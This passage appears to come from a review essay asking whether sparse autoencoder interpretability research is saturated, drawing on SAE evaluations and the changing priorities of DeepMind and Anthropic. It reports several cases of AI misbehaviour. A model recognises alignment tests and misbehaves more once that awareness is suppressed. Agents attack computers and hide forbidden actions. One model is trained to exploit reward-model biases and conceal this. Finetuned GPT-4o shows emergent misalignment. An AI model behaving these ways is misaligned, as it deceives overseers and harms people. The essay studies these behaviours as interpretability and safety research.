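Gerasimov's team measured the effect of the seed much more finely. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents and a different seed, on the same activations from GPT-2, a small, old language model. For each latent in one SAE, they looked for a match in each of the other 95, meaning a latent whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original's.

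The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but few latents were close to that average. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. The unstable latents fired less often, and their automatic descriptions were mostly about surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of those descriptions, compared with 11.3% of the descriptions of stable latents.

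The unstable latents also had less effect on the model. The team deleted latents from the reconstruction, removing four unstable ones for every stable one to make up for how rarely the unstable ones fire. Deleting the stable latents still did far more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions.

An unstable latent may still reflect real structure in the model. For example, a model might spread some information over three dimensions. One SAE could learn the three axes as its latents, while another learns three different perpendicular directions, including an equal mixture of the axes. The cosine between that mixture and each axis is 1/√3, or about 0.58, so by the 0.7 rule it matches none of them. Yet the two sets of latents cover the same space. Gerasimov and colleagues found this pattern in their SAEs, where individual unstable latents rarely recurred but the lower-dimensional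 region they covered together did.

The latents that matter most are largely reproducible, which is encouraging for anyone who uses them. The complete list is harder to trust. If several sets of directions describe a region equally well, more training can't show which set is the model's own, because there may be no right answer.

The team also found a practical remedy for some of the instability. They pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the ones most likely to recur. After brief further training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one.

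### What the reconstruction leaves out

Even a large SAE loses part of the activation, and the damage that OpenAI measured in GPT-4 was not unusual. Bushnaq (*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, 2024) estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time at a single layer usually cut a model's effective compute to less than a tenth or a hundredth of its original level. To follow a computation through the model, researchers have to insert SAEs at several layers, which may make the damage worse.

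Bushnaq also warned that an SAE could be missing many features even if prediction error rises only slightly. It might capture only 10% of the features and still raise the model's loss by just a fraction of a unit. Nanda agreed in a reply, but guessed that SAEs could be useful anyway.

The part that the reconstruction misses has at least two possible explanations. It may consist of rare features that a larger dictionary would include, or it may not be a sum of a few directions, in which case no dictionary of this kind will capture it. We can't distinguish between these from the size of the error. At least some of the missing part is useful information, because DeepMind's probes for harmful requests did worse on unfamiliar data when they were given only the reconstruction.

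### Features that researchers planted

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so researchers also test SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. An SAE that fails this test has missed features that are known to exist. Conjecture's encouraging 2022 toy result used twice as many features as dimensions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tried a much harder case, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and about 20 active at a time. They gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and sparsity.

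In the more realistic version, feature frequencies ranged from about one activation in 16 to one in 316,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7–9% of the true features. TopK, which the often-quoted figure of 9% leaves out, recovered 43%.

An SAE can miss over 90% of the features and still explain most of the variance, in large part because some features are much more common than others. When feature frequencies are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over that range, the most common 9% of features produce about 59% of all the activity. The SAEs found almost exclusively common features, so an SAE with a good reconstruction score may be missing the features that a safety researcher cares about, if those are rare.

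When Korznikov and colleagues made every feature equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them but BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200, so unequal frequencies were only part of the problem.

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) replied with a different way of finding the strengths. An ordinary encoder computes them in one step, with the same weights for every activation. Their method, ConSDL, instead uses sparse coding, which searches for the best strengths for each activation separately, given the current dictionary. It then corrects the underestimation that the sparsity penalty causes, updates the dictionary, and repeats. An extra penalty stops latents that fire together from becoming near-duplicates.

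Ordinary SAEs did well on the easier synthetic data and badly on the harder kind. With 768 dimensions and about 3,000 equally common features, the directions learned by the original SAE design had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the true ones. With about 12,000 features, this fell to 0.37, and searching for better feature strengths afterwards hardly helped because the learned dictionary was wrong. ConSDL recovered nearly everything in all 16 settings, which varied the number of features and how unequal their frequencies were.

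The two papers also report conflicting results for TopK. It was almost perfect in Korznikov's test with equally common features, but in Choi's test with about 9,000 features its average cosine was only 0.23, compared with 0.78 for the original design. Whether a design can recover the features evidently depends on the details of the artificial data, and nobody knows which details resemble a real model. In Korznikov's main test, for example, features occurred independently, though the team also ran SAEs on SynthSAEBench, a 2026 benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso that includes correlated features. A benchmark like this gives designers a measurable flaw to work on, but it can't prove that real features exist.

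On real vision and language models, ConSDL's dictionaries were 17.6% more consistent across seeds than the average of six SAE designs, and its feature strengths were 35.9% more consistent. In the synthetic tests, methods that were more consistent also recovered more of the truth, with a correlation of 0.90 for the dictionaries. But those tests assumed that activations are sparse sums of directions, so they can't show that more consistent methods also recover more of the truth in a real model. Choi and colleagues have also built the kind of stronger algorithm that Bricken's team avoided in 2023 because they feared it would find features that the model itself can't extract.

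### Random networks and random directions

A method can also find features where there are none. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it didn't correct for the huge number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI interpretability has the same problem.

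In a 2025 experiment, Heap, Lawson and others trained SAEs on language models with random weights. These models had learned nothing, but automated methods still produced plausible explanations for the SAEs' latents. A random network still passes on information about which words it received, so a latent can respond to a recognisable group of words. A readable latent may therefore reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model learned.

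Méloux and colleagues say that linear probes and several other methods have the same weakness, so that is no reason to prefer probes to SAEs. They propose testing each finding against an explicit alternative, such as a random network.

Korznikov's team applied a similar check to the SAE. They trained ordinary SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B, and for comparison trained others with some parts fixed at or near random values. The best of these comparison versions let each latent's direction move only a limited distance from its random starting point. It scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on classification with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on the test of whether an edit can make the model place Paris in Japan. Chanin's audit had found the Paris test to be one of the better ones.

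The comparison is less damning than those numbers suggest, because training could still change that version's random directions substantially. Each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction of length 1 could still learn a component of up to 0.6 perpendicular to its starting point. That is large compared with the cosine between two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, which is typically about 0.02.

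Freezing the directions completely lowered the variance explained by JumpReLU SAEs from 0.85 to 0.58, and the Paris score of BatchTopK SAEs from about 0.73 to about 0.6. Only single-latent classification stayed level, at 0.70 in one comparison. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, one will probably correlate with almost any label.

So SAEs do learn something in training, but several popular scores barely reflect it. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. The results matter for saturation mainly because they show that some early successes were weaker evidence than they seemed. High interpretability scores helped persuade people that the method worked, but a dictionary that has learned much less can score almost as well.

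### Goodfire's challenge to superposition

All these tests rest on the assumption that a model's neurons are too tangled to read directly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputes this and argues that the field misread its classic evidence for superposition, some of which Cammarata had helped to find.

That evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model. One neuron responded to both cats and cars, apparently at random. Cammarata now thinks it detected a V shape found in both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary. The model also seemed to store a car feature across a set of dog neurons. Superposition would require later neurons to read that combination back out, and Cammarata found none that did.

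The retraining experiment is more persuasive. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than the mix of unrelated concepts we would expect if networks use superposition when they run out of neurons.

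For language models, Cammarata reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that treats the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation as separate units. About 90% of these units had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model. Cammarata acknowledges that the new percentages depend on what counts as one job and how weak an activation can be and still count, and describes the essay as a working hypothesis.

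In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reported measurements on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. A judge model given a neuron's description could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That accuracy needs to be compared with a random baseline, since Korznikov's partly random latents scored 0.88 on a fairly similar test.

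*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by an outside group that posts as inneratom-ai, tested whether the first result holds elsewhere. The group kept the 2.9% limit and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to stay within it. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, which fits Goodfire's account. But the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, too many for a person to follow at once even if every neuron were readable. The group had not yet tested the claim that 90% of neurons have one main job.

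Neel Nanda called the work interesting but not a significant update to the overall picture, and Chris Potts of Stanford University saw little more than a hunch, according to the same news summary. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which texts the results rest on and wanted tests on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. Such tests matter for safety because interpretability is most useful when a model does something unexpected.

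Some support also comes from outside Goodfire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. One neuron fired on inputs that seem unrelated, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it added the word "John" for both. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

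If Goodfire is right, SAEs trained on neurons lose much of their purpose, including the one Bricken's team trained on 512 neurons in 2023. But readable neurons would not make Gerasimov's and Korznikov's SAEs pointless, because both were trained on the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because the residual stream has much more need for compression.

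Neurons might still be an alternative to SAEs. Each neuron adds one fixed direction to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation, so the model already contains a dictionary that needs no extra training. This dictionary is incomplete because attention layers also write to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. If results like these hold up, another method could replace SAEs while it is still unclear whether their features are real, as happened with principal component analysis.

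### Which flaws look fixable

| Finding | Fixable flaw or limit of principle | What remains disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | Mostly fixable, by changing the loss | How much accuracy is worth giving up for it |
| Latents depend on dictionary size | Probably a limit of principle | Whether models have one correct level of detail |
| Latents depend on the seed | Some of each | How much of the ambiguity better training can remove |
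| Reconstruction error | Unknown | Whether the missing part consists of rare features |
| Missed features in synthetic data | Fixable, at least in those data | Whether the data resemble real activations |
| High scores for random networks | A flaw in the tests, fixable with baselines | How far it undermines earlier results |
| Readable neurons | A challenge to the premise | Whether they stay readable on unusual inputs, and whether the residual stream differs |

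The limits that hold in principle are mostly reasons to doubt that a complete list of features is possible. If part of a model's activation space has no preferred set of directions, no SAE can produce such a list. This was already true in 2022, so the lack of a complete list is poor evidence of saturation.

Work on the fixable flaws was still producing large gains in 2026, which suggests that its marginal return had not yet fallen very low. Sparse coding and pooled dictionaries both made SAE-style results more reproducible. But Gerasimov's more stable SAE was competitive with an ordinary one on SAEBench, not clearly better, so consistency across seeds could turn out to be another internal metric that improves without making SAEs more useful.

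## When leading teams move their effort

Google DeepMind's interpretability team designed several of the best-known SAEs and released the dictionaries that all four of the early negative studies used. Its decision in March 2025 to put less effort into SAEs was stronger evidence than one more failed test, because the team based it on everything it knew about the method, including results that nobody outside had seen.

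### What a departure can reveal

Failed experiments rarely become papers, so a team that has worked on a method for a year knows about failures that outsiders don't. The March announcement, which Smith and colleagues released as a collection of notes they didn't think would make a good paper, included some of these. One note compares several ways of retraining SAEs on chat data, all of which did about equally well. Without it, another group might have spent months finding that out. A team that has built its code, expertise and reputation around a method also has a lot to lose by leaving, so it is unlikely to leave without good reason.

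But teams also leave agendas that are still productive, and they may do so because they have found something better to do that isn't open to anyone else. Anthropic's researchers can study the inside of a new Claude model before outsiders can, and they can read transcripts from its training. Google DeepMind's team thinks this access is one reason a small group at Anthropic, led by Jack Lindsey, has been so successful. If that group drops SAEs to study a new model, a student with a downloaded dictionary learns little from that decision, because the student doesn't have the same alternative.

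A team may also move because it wants results sooner. Suppose its members come to believe there is an even chance that dangerous AI systems will arrive within five years. A project that would produce results in six years then loses about half its value to them, while one that would take six months loses very little, even though neither project has changed. Finally, a team may be copying other teams, in which case its departure adds no evidence of saturation.

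### DeepMind's decision in March 2025

Smith's team announced that it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". It had just seen SAEs lose to linear probes at detecting harmful requests, and it knew of similar results on other tasks. The team stressed that it wasn't committing to abandon SAEs and didn't think everyone else should give up on them. It would keep them as a tool, and was particularly hopeful about using them to explore puzzling behaviour in models.

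The team had given up the hope that SAEs, with a little extra work, would make models easy to understand in general. This explains its most quoted remark, that the field was probably somewhat over-invested in SAEs. The team thought the field's large investment had made most sense as a bet on a transformative result. Once that result looked unlikely, the team considered the investment too large, even if SAEs were still as useful for everyday purposes as people had thought.

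Calling an agenda over-invested comes close to calling it saturated, because it implies that the next researcher would achieve more elsewhere. But the team presented its claim of over-investment as speculation, and did not estimate how many people were working on SAEs or what they could have found by doing something else.

The team also said it might go back to SAE work if it found a particularly important and tractable research direction, or if there was significant progress on the core problems. It described SAE projects that it would like other people to do. A researcher could take a known flaw, work out its cause, try a fix and check whether the flaw had shrunk, as had happened with absorption and Matryoshka SAEs. Others could look for ways to train SAEs of acceptable quality with much less compute, or for other methods with similar effects. So the team thought the return was low for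 work on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, which had taken up much of its own time, but not for all SAE work.

Smith and colleagues wrote in the announcement that it is extremely hard to tell fundamental flaws from fixable ones, so they couldn't say with any confidence which flaws future SAEs would still have. An insider's opinion would have been most valuable on this question.

### The wider turn in December 2025

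Nine months later the same team announced a much larger change. It had given up complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as its main goal and turned to what it called pragmatic interpretability. In this approach, researchers start from a goal that matters for safety, find a task on today's models that tracks progress towards it, and try the simplest methods first. If prompting or a linear probe solves the problem, they stop there.

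The team gave two groups of reasons, one of which was about changes in AI. By 2025, models were showing behaviour that safety researchers could previously only speculate about, such as recognising when they were being tested. Researchers had also become better at training a model to have a known hidden goal, which gives an interpretability method something definite to find.

The other group of reasons was that progress towards complete reverse-engineering had been slower than the team had hoped, and that SAEs still had a large reconstruction error that showed no sign of going away. The team added that larger SAEs keep finding new concepts in what smaller ones had left as error, which suggests that the error contains real information and isn't just interference. But the team thought its strongest argument was that the new approach seemed to be working.

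Its main example came from Anthropic. In Anthropic's usual alignment tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had become good at recognising tests. When Lindsey's group subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. No direction, including those from SAEs, worked better than one taken from a single pair of contrasting prompts. In 2024, DeepMind's team would have expected SAEs to make it easier to steer against an abstract concept like this one.

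This is evidence about what SAEs yield, but it also shows how closely the leading teams follow each other's results. Nanda's talk the same week, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), also drew on the Sonnet example. If both companies later spend less on SAEs partly because of the same experiment, that experiment should count only once as evidence.

DeepMind's team made one direct comparison of marginal returns. It wrote that it was much easier to have a massive impact in reasoning model interpretability than in SAEs, because fewer people had explored reasoning models. In an appendix, the team had an imagined critic ask whether ambitious reverse-engineering was really overcrowded, and conceded that this was hard to tell. Its actions were also mixed, since three weeks after the post it announced Gemma Scope 2, a second free collection of dictionaries.

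### Anthropic's transcoders and crosscoders

By March 2025, Anthropic also seemed to have moved away from SAEs and was putting its effort into transcoders and crosscoders, which are close relatives of the SAE.

A transcoder uses the same formulas as an SAE, but it predicts the output y of one component of the model from that component's input x, rather than reconstructing x. The component is usually a layer of neurons. The transcoder therefore approximates a step of the model's computation, while an SAE describes the result of a step.

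This helps researchers trace causes. With SAEs at two layers, they can see that one latent is active early and another later, but the neurons in between are hard to read. With transcoders, they can calculate the direct effect of an early latent i on the score of a later latent j as fᵢ × (dᵢ · wⱼ), where fᵢ is the early latent's strength, dᵢ is its direction and wⱼ holds the later latent's encoder weights. If fᵢ is 2 and dᵢ · wⱼ is 0.3, latent i adds 0.6 to the score of latent j. (This leaves out the indirect routes through other parts of the model, and the rescaling that models apply between layers.)

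A crosscoder reads several layers together and rebuilds all of them from one shared set of latents. Writing xˡ for the activation at layer l, its encoder is

fᵢ = ReLU(Σₗ wᵢˡ · xˡ + bᵢ)

and each latent has a separate direction dᵢˡ for every layer it helps to rebuild. If a model carries the concept of a bridge through ten layers, ten separate SAEs would each need a latent for it, and a researcher would have to notice that the ten belong together. A crosscoder can use one.

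A count of the teams that had given up on SAEs by the spring of 2025 should have included DeepMind but not Anthropic. Anthropic had changed what its sparse dictionaries were for, but it was still training them in the hope of explaining whole models. Smith and colleagues had said their pessimism also applied to transcoders and crosscoders, and in December DeepMind's team wrote that these had similar strengths and weaknesses to SAEs. The two best-informed teams therefore disagreed about the whole family of methods. In an essay that spring, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a "tantalizing possibility" that people could understand the inner workings of AI before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful. He had reasons to sound hopeful as chief executive, but Anthropic was also paying for the research.

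For SAEs in the narrow sense, Anthropic's move looks more like replacement by a better method than like saturation, and the replacement was only partial. In its *Circuits Updates* of June 2026, Anthropic published work on a new variant, the turn-averaged SAE, by researchers from its fellowship programme, who called SAEs "a valuable tool".

### Anthropic's change of priorities in December 2026

The clearer break came on 3 December 2026, when Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had tried to understand models fully, by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now gave more weight to research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studying model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

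Most of Lindsey's reasons concerned new needs. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read a model's outputs may miss more of what it is doing. Anthropic had found this in Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems had also attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators wanted to know what these systems were "thinking" when they acted, a natural question for an interpretability team.

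Another reason Lindsey gave was that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text was turning out to be tractable. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) had introduced one such method that May in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

### Sorting the reasons

| Decision | Reasons about returns | Reasons about new needs or options | What the team kept |
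|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, March 2025 | SAEs lost to simpler methods on practical tasks | Reasoning models and deliberately deceptive models to study | SAEs as a tool, especially for debugging |
| Anthropic, by March 2025 | SAEs describe activations but not the steps between them | A way to trace those steps | Sparse dictionaries, including some SAE work |
| DeepMind, December 2025 | Slow progress on reverse-engineering, persistent reconstruction error | Safety-relevant behaviour in real models, possibly little time left | SAEs for discovering the unexpected |
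| Anthropic, December 2026 | A complete account of a model proved difficult | Misbehaving agents, reasoning that models don't write down | Basic research on model cognition and generalisation |

Only the first of these decisions rested mainly on SAE results. The two later ones concerned the much larger goal of understanding a model completely. SAEs had served that goal, but a team could also pursue or abandon it independently of them.

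If SAEs had done well, DeepMind would probably not have deprioritised them in March 2025. Anthropic would still have needed staff to investigate agents that broke into other people's systems. But if SAEs had been excellent at revealing reasoning the agents didn't write down, those investigations would have been a reason to do more SAE research. So Anthropic's new needs don't fully explain why its team changed methods, and the team's choice of other tools is weak evidence that SAEs were yielding less than the alternatives.

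### Private doubts and public announcements

Teams announce a change of direction well after their leaders begin to doubt the old one. Nanda's profile on the MATS website dates his growing pessimism about ambitious interpretability to the middle of 2024. In July of that year his team published the JumpReLU design and gave early access to Gemma Scope, and in December he and his co-authors published two more designs. The team publicly changed course in March 2025, roughly nine months after his pessimism began to grow. A student choosing a project in the autumn of 2024 would have seen a leading team releasing tools and designs, and would have had little way of knowing about its leader's doubts.

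The gap may be smaller than it looks. People who have changed their minds may remember having doubts earlier than they did, and someone can be pessimistic about fully understanding a model but optimistic about SAEs. Nanda distinguished the two in an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2025. He thought the most ambitious vision of interpretability was "probably dead", and that SAEs, the field's biggest bet, had fallen short of expectations. But he said that overall he had moved from seeing a low chance of an incredibly big deal to seeing a high chance of a medium big deal, which is not obviously a worse bet. He also thought interpretability was probably too popular relative to other alignment research, though it still needed people.

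Anthropic also announced its shift late. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that priorities had shifted substantially "over the past year", so the team had made much of the change before outsiders read about it.

Many moves never become public. In the comments on Google DeepMind's December post, one long-standing critic of interpretability thanked Nanda for writing it and added, "Most people pivot quietly." Counting announcements therefore misses many departures and mostly picks up those of teams prominent or candid enough to explain themselves. Watching which projects a team starts or hires for might work better, but outsiders can rarely see those either.

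### How departures can feed on each other

In a 1992 paper on fads and customs, the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed that sensible people can copy each other even when their own evidence points the other way, a pattern they called an informational cascade. The same reasoning applies to research teams.

Suppose an agenda is equally likely to be saturated or not, and each team has private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. The teams decide one after another whether to leave. Each team can see what earlier teams decided but not their evidence, and it leaves if it thinks the agenda is more likely saturated than not. A team that thinks both are equally likely follows its own evidence.

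The first team has nothing else to go on, so if it leaves, everyone can infer that its evidence pointed to saturation. That multiplies the odds of saturation by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. If the second team's evidence points the other way, the two cancel out and it stays. So if the second team leaves as well, its evidence must also have pointed to saturation, and the odds are now

(7/3)² = 49/9

Even if the third team's own evidence suggests that the agenda is healthy, the odds of saturation fall only to 49/9 × 3/7 = 7/3, a 70% chance, so the team leaves anyway.

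The third team would have left whatever its evidence was, so nobody learns anything from its departure. The same is true of every later team. An observer who has watched ten teams leave should therefore put the probability of saturation at 49/58, or about 84%, the same as after two. If the observer mistakenly treated the ten departures as independent, the odds would be (7/3)¹⁰ and the probability 99.98%.

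The copying is reasonable for each team but wasteful for the field. If the agenda is healthy, the first two teams both have misleading evidence 9% of the time and both have accurate evidence 49% of the time. Otherwise their evidence cancels out and the next two teams start afresh. A healthy agenda therefore loses everyone with probability 9/(9 + 49), or about 16%. If eleven teams instead published their evidence and went with the majority, they would be wrong about 8% of the time.

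These cascades are fragile because so little evidence supports them. Suppose someone publishes a positive result after two departures, and it is as reliable as one team's private evidence. The odds drop from 49/9 to 7/3, and a team whose own evidence is favourable is back at even odds, so it stays. From then on, people can learn from what teams do.

### Whether opinion on SAEs cascaded

DeepMind's departure differs from those in the model because the team published its evidence with its decision. Anyone could examine the datasets and scores and disagree, so a careful reader didn't have to guess what the team knew. But someone who heard only that DeepMind had moved on was in the same position as the model's third team, particularly if they wrongly counted Anthropic's transcoders as a second departure.

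Chris Potts, a co-author of AxBench, thinks the field's opinion of SAEs changed for the wrong reasons. In Potts's account, researchers converged on SAEs from May 2024 without much experimental evidence and gave little weight to most negative evaluations. Attitudes changed only when influential insiders began to criticise SAEs. Potts thinks the reaction was abrupt and went too far, as if the limits of one tool showed that the whole field doesn't work.

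The simple model can't produce this pattern because all its teams are equally well informed, but it can if some teams have better evidence. Suppose two teams have entered SAE research on evidence that is 70% reliable, so the odds in favour of the agenda are 49/9 and everyone else follows. An outsider with equally reliable evidence against SAEs would still follow them. But if an insider has evidence against SAEs that is 90% reliable, the odds are divided by 9 and fall to 49/81, a 38% chance that the agenda is healthy, so the insider leaves.

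After that, the next team has reason to use its own evidence again. If that evidence is also negative and the team leaves, the team after it will leave regardless of its own evidence. So once a single insider has ended a rush into an agenda, one follower can start a rush out of it.

The fit is suggestive, but there is little evidence that this happened. The evidence is mainly Potts's recollection, and Potts helped write one of the evaluations that, on this account, people ignored until insiders spoke. Nobody surveyed researchers before and after March 2025. The timing also has a simpler explanation. The four main negative studies all appeared in the six months up to and including DeepMind's announcement, so opinion might have turned then no matter who spoke.

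The claim that opinion became too negative is easier to support. DeepMind's team had said that SAEs were useful for discovering unexpected things and that it was still excited about some SAE research. People who concluded that SAEs don't work at all, or that interpretability doesn't, went well beyond that. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, described reactions to the whole field that ranged from scepticism to dismissal while its successes were multiplying.

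Researchers' stated views changed more than their work did, so if there was a cascade, it was mostly one of opinion. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap still described most interpretability tools as relying on learned features such as those of SAEs and transcoders, on directions in activations, or on models that describe activations in words.

### The case for staying

Four days after DeepMind's December post, Leo Gao of OpenAI, first author on the study that introduced TopK SAEs, defended the older goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. Gao (2025) gave two main reasons in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. First, when several explanations fit a model's outward behaviour, understanding the mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is going on. Gao compared this to using a debugger instead of guessing from a program's printouts. Second, future systems may be very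 different from today's, and a safety method is more likely to keep working if people know why it works.

In the comments on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objected that a full human understanding of an AI system looks unattainable because the world is very detailed, AI systems absorb much of that detail, and no person could hold all of it. A weaker goal, such as being able to answer any particular question given enough time, may be possible, but it is less clear that this goal requires a complete decomposition.

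Other defenders appealed to the history of science. One commenter on DeepMind's post argued that the most important breakthroughs are nearly impossible to justify in advance, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin limiting themselves to plans that would work within ten years. DeepMind's team had already accepted that undirected research might produce the largest discoveries, and reported that its own members disagreed about how much of it to do. But the team expected the field to do too much of it, because many researchers enjoy it, and its advice was about what one more researcher should do, not the whole field. The examples of Newton and Darwin show how valuable the best curiosity-driven work has been, but not how much one more person doing it would add.

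These defenders mostly favored approaches other than SAEs. Gao's main example of recent progress was circuit sparsity, in which researchers train a model with most of its connections set to zero so that its circuits are small enough to follow. Cammarata thinks the outlook for understanding whole networks is far better than he had feared, but he bases that hope on neurons, not SAEs. Goodfire, where he works, makes a similar case for trying to understand whole networks in *on optimism for interpretability*, though it also has a commercial interest in interpretability. *A Pragmatic Vision* and its critics disagreed about the goal, but both looked mainly to methods other than SAEs. Changing needs or shorter horizons could explain either company's announcement more easily than they could explain this agreement.

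How long to persist also depends on why someone is doing the research. Potts points out that DeepMind's team gave complete reverse-engineering only about four years, when a goal that ambitious might take forty. A team that wants to reduce risks from AI systems expected within five years has a good reason to leave a project that might take that long. Given the same facts about SAEs, a university researcher who wants to know how neural networks work can reasonably stay.

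Some people also saw an advantage in the disagreement. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) argued that the pragmatic and ambitious camps had each identified something important and missed something. One participant in the discussion of Gao's post was glad that OpenAI and DeepMind were taking complementary approaches, because the field would learn more than if everyone followed the same one. If teams divide the work this way, one may leave an agenda because another capable team is staying, and its departure is then poor evidence that the agenda is saturated.

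## What sparse autoencoders delivered after March 2025

Researchers kept publishing papers on SAEs after Google DeepMind's announcement, but a field can produce many papers and little useful knowledge. To judge whether the agenda was saturated, we need results that changed a decision, such as what a company does to a model before release, or that beat a simpler method given the same information. Lamsiyah and colleagues separate four claims about SAEs: an SAE recovers the true structure of the activations, people can interpret its latents, the latents take part in the model's own computation, and they help with a stated task. Only the fourth describes a practical benefit, and an SAE can succeed at any of the four while failing at the others.

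Improving SAEs can also have very different returns from using them. A better design is valuable only if someone later does more with it than the old design allowed. Someone who uses an SAE gets a result directly, often from one that other people trained earlier. Most of the notable results after March 2025 came from using SAEs.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and others at Anthropic published a test of interpretability tools called the auditing game. They gave a model a hidden objective, and researchers who didn't know the objective tried to discover it. Google DeepMind's team lists extracting this objective among the things SAEs had proved useful for.

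Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the experiment, describe how the model got its objective of exploiting errors in the reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training. In the first stage, the trainers added invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. In the second stage, they trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and conceal it. An investigator who notices individual biases still has to work out what connects them.

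The game's weakness is that the invented documents state the answer. DeepMind's team points out that the researchers received a dataset containing some of these documents, so some solutions amounted to "a fancy semantic search". An SAE can work as a search engine because looking up the texts that most activate a latent may turn up the invented documents. In a later Anthropic study led by Trenton Bricken, automated investigators succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents.

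Ordinary text search could also solve the problem. When Fraser-Taliente's automated investigators could search only the first-stage training data, they often typed "reward model" or something similar and found the documents almost immediately. A company that audits its own model has the training data, so a tool that picks out the relevant part is useful. But a model that developed a bad goal by accident probably wouldn't have documents explaining that goal in its training data.

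### The toxic persona latent

A stronger result came from OpenAI in June 2025. Other researchers had found that GPT-4o, when finetuned to write insecure code, also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) showed that finetuning on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance had the same effect. After training on bad car advice, the model told someone who needed money quickly to rob a bank.

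Nobody had expected car advice to have this effect, so the team didn't know which concept to build a probe for. They used an SAE with 2.1 million latents to compare the model before and after finetuning, a method called model diffing. They ran both versions on 44 test questions and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had increased. They then steered the model with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that most strongly caused misalignment in the original model and suppressed it in the finetuned ones. They read the texts that activated these latents only after selecting them.

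The most effective latent, which the team named "toxic persona", responded to quotes from morally questionable characters. Several others responded to sarcasm or satirical bad advice. The model learned to imitate many characters from its original training text. These findings suggest that finetuning on bad advice makes it more likely to play a character who would give such advice, and that the misalignment spreads because this character also behaves badly on other subjects.

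Monitoring the latent could also let developers detect bad finetuning data before the model's answers reveal a problem. When only 5% of the data was bad, the latent's activation rose substantially, but the team's ordinary test found no misaligned answers. Such answers appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

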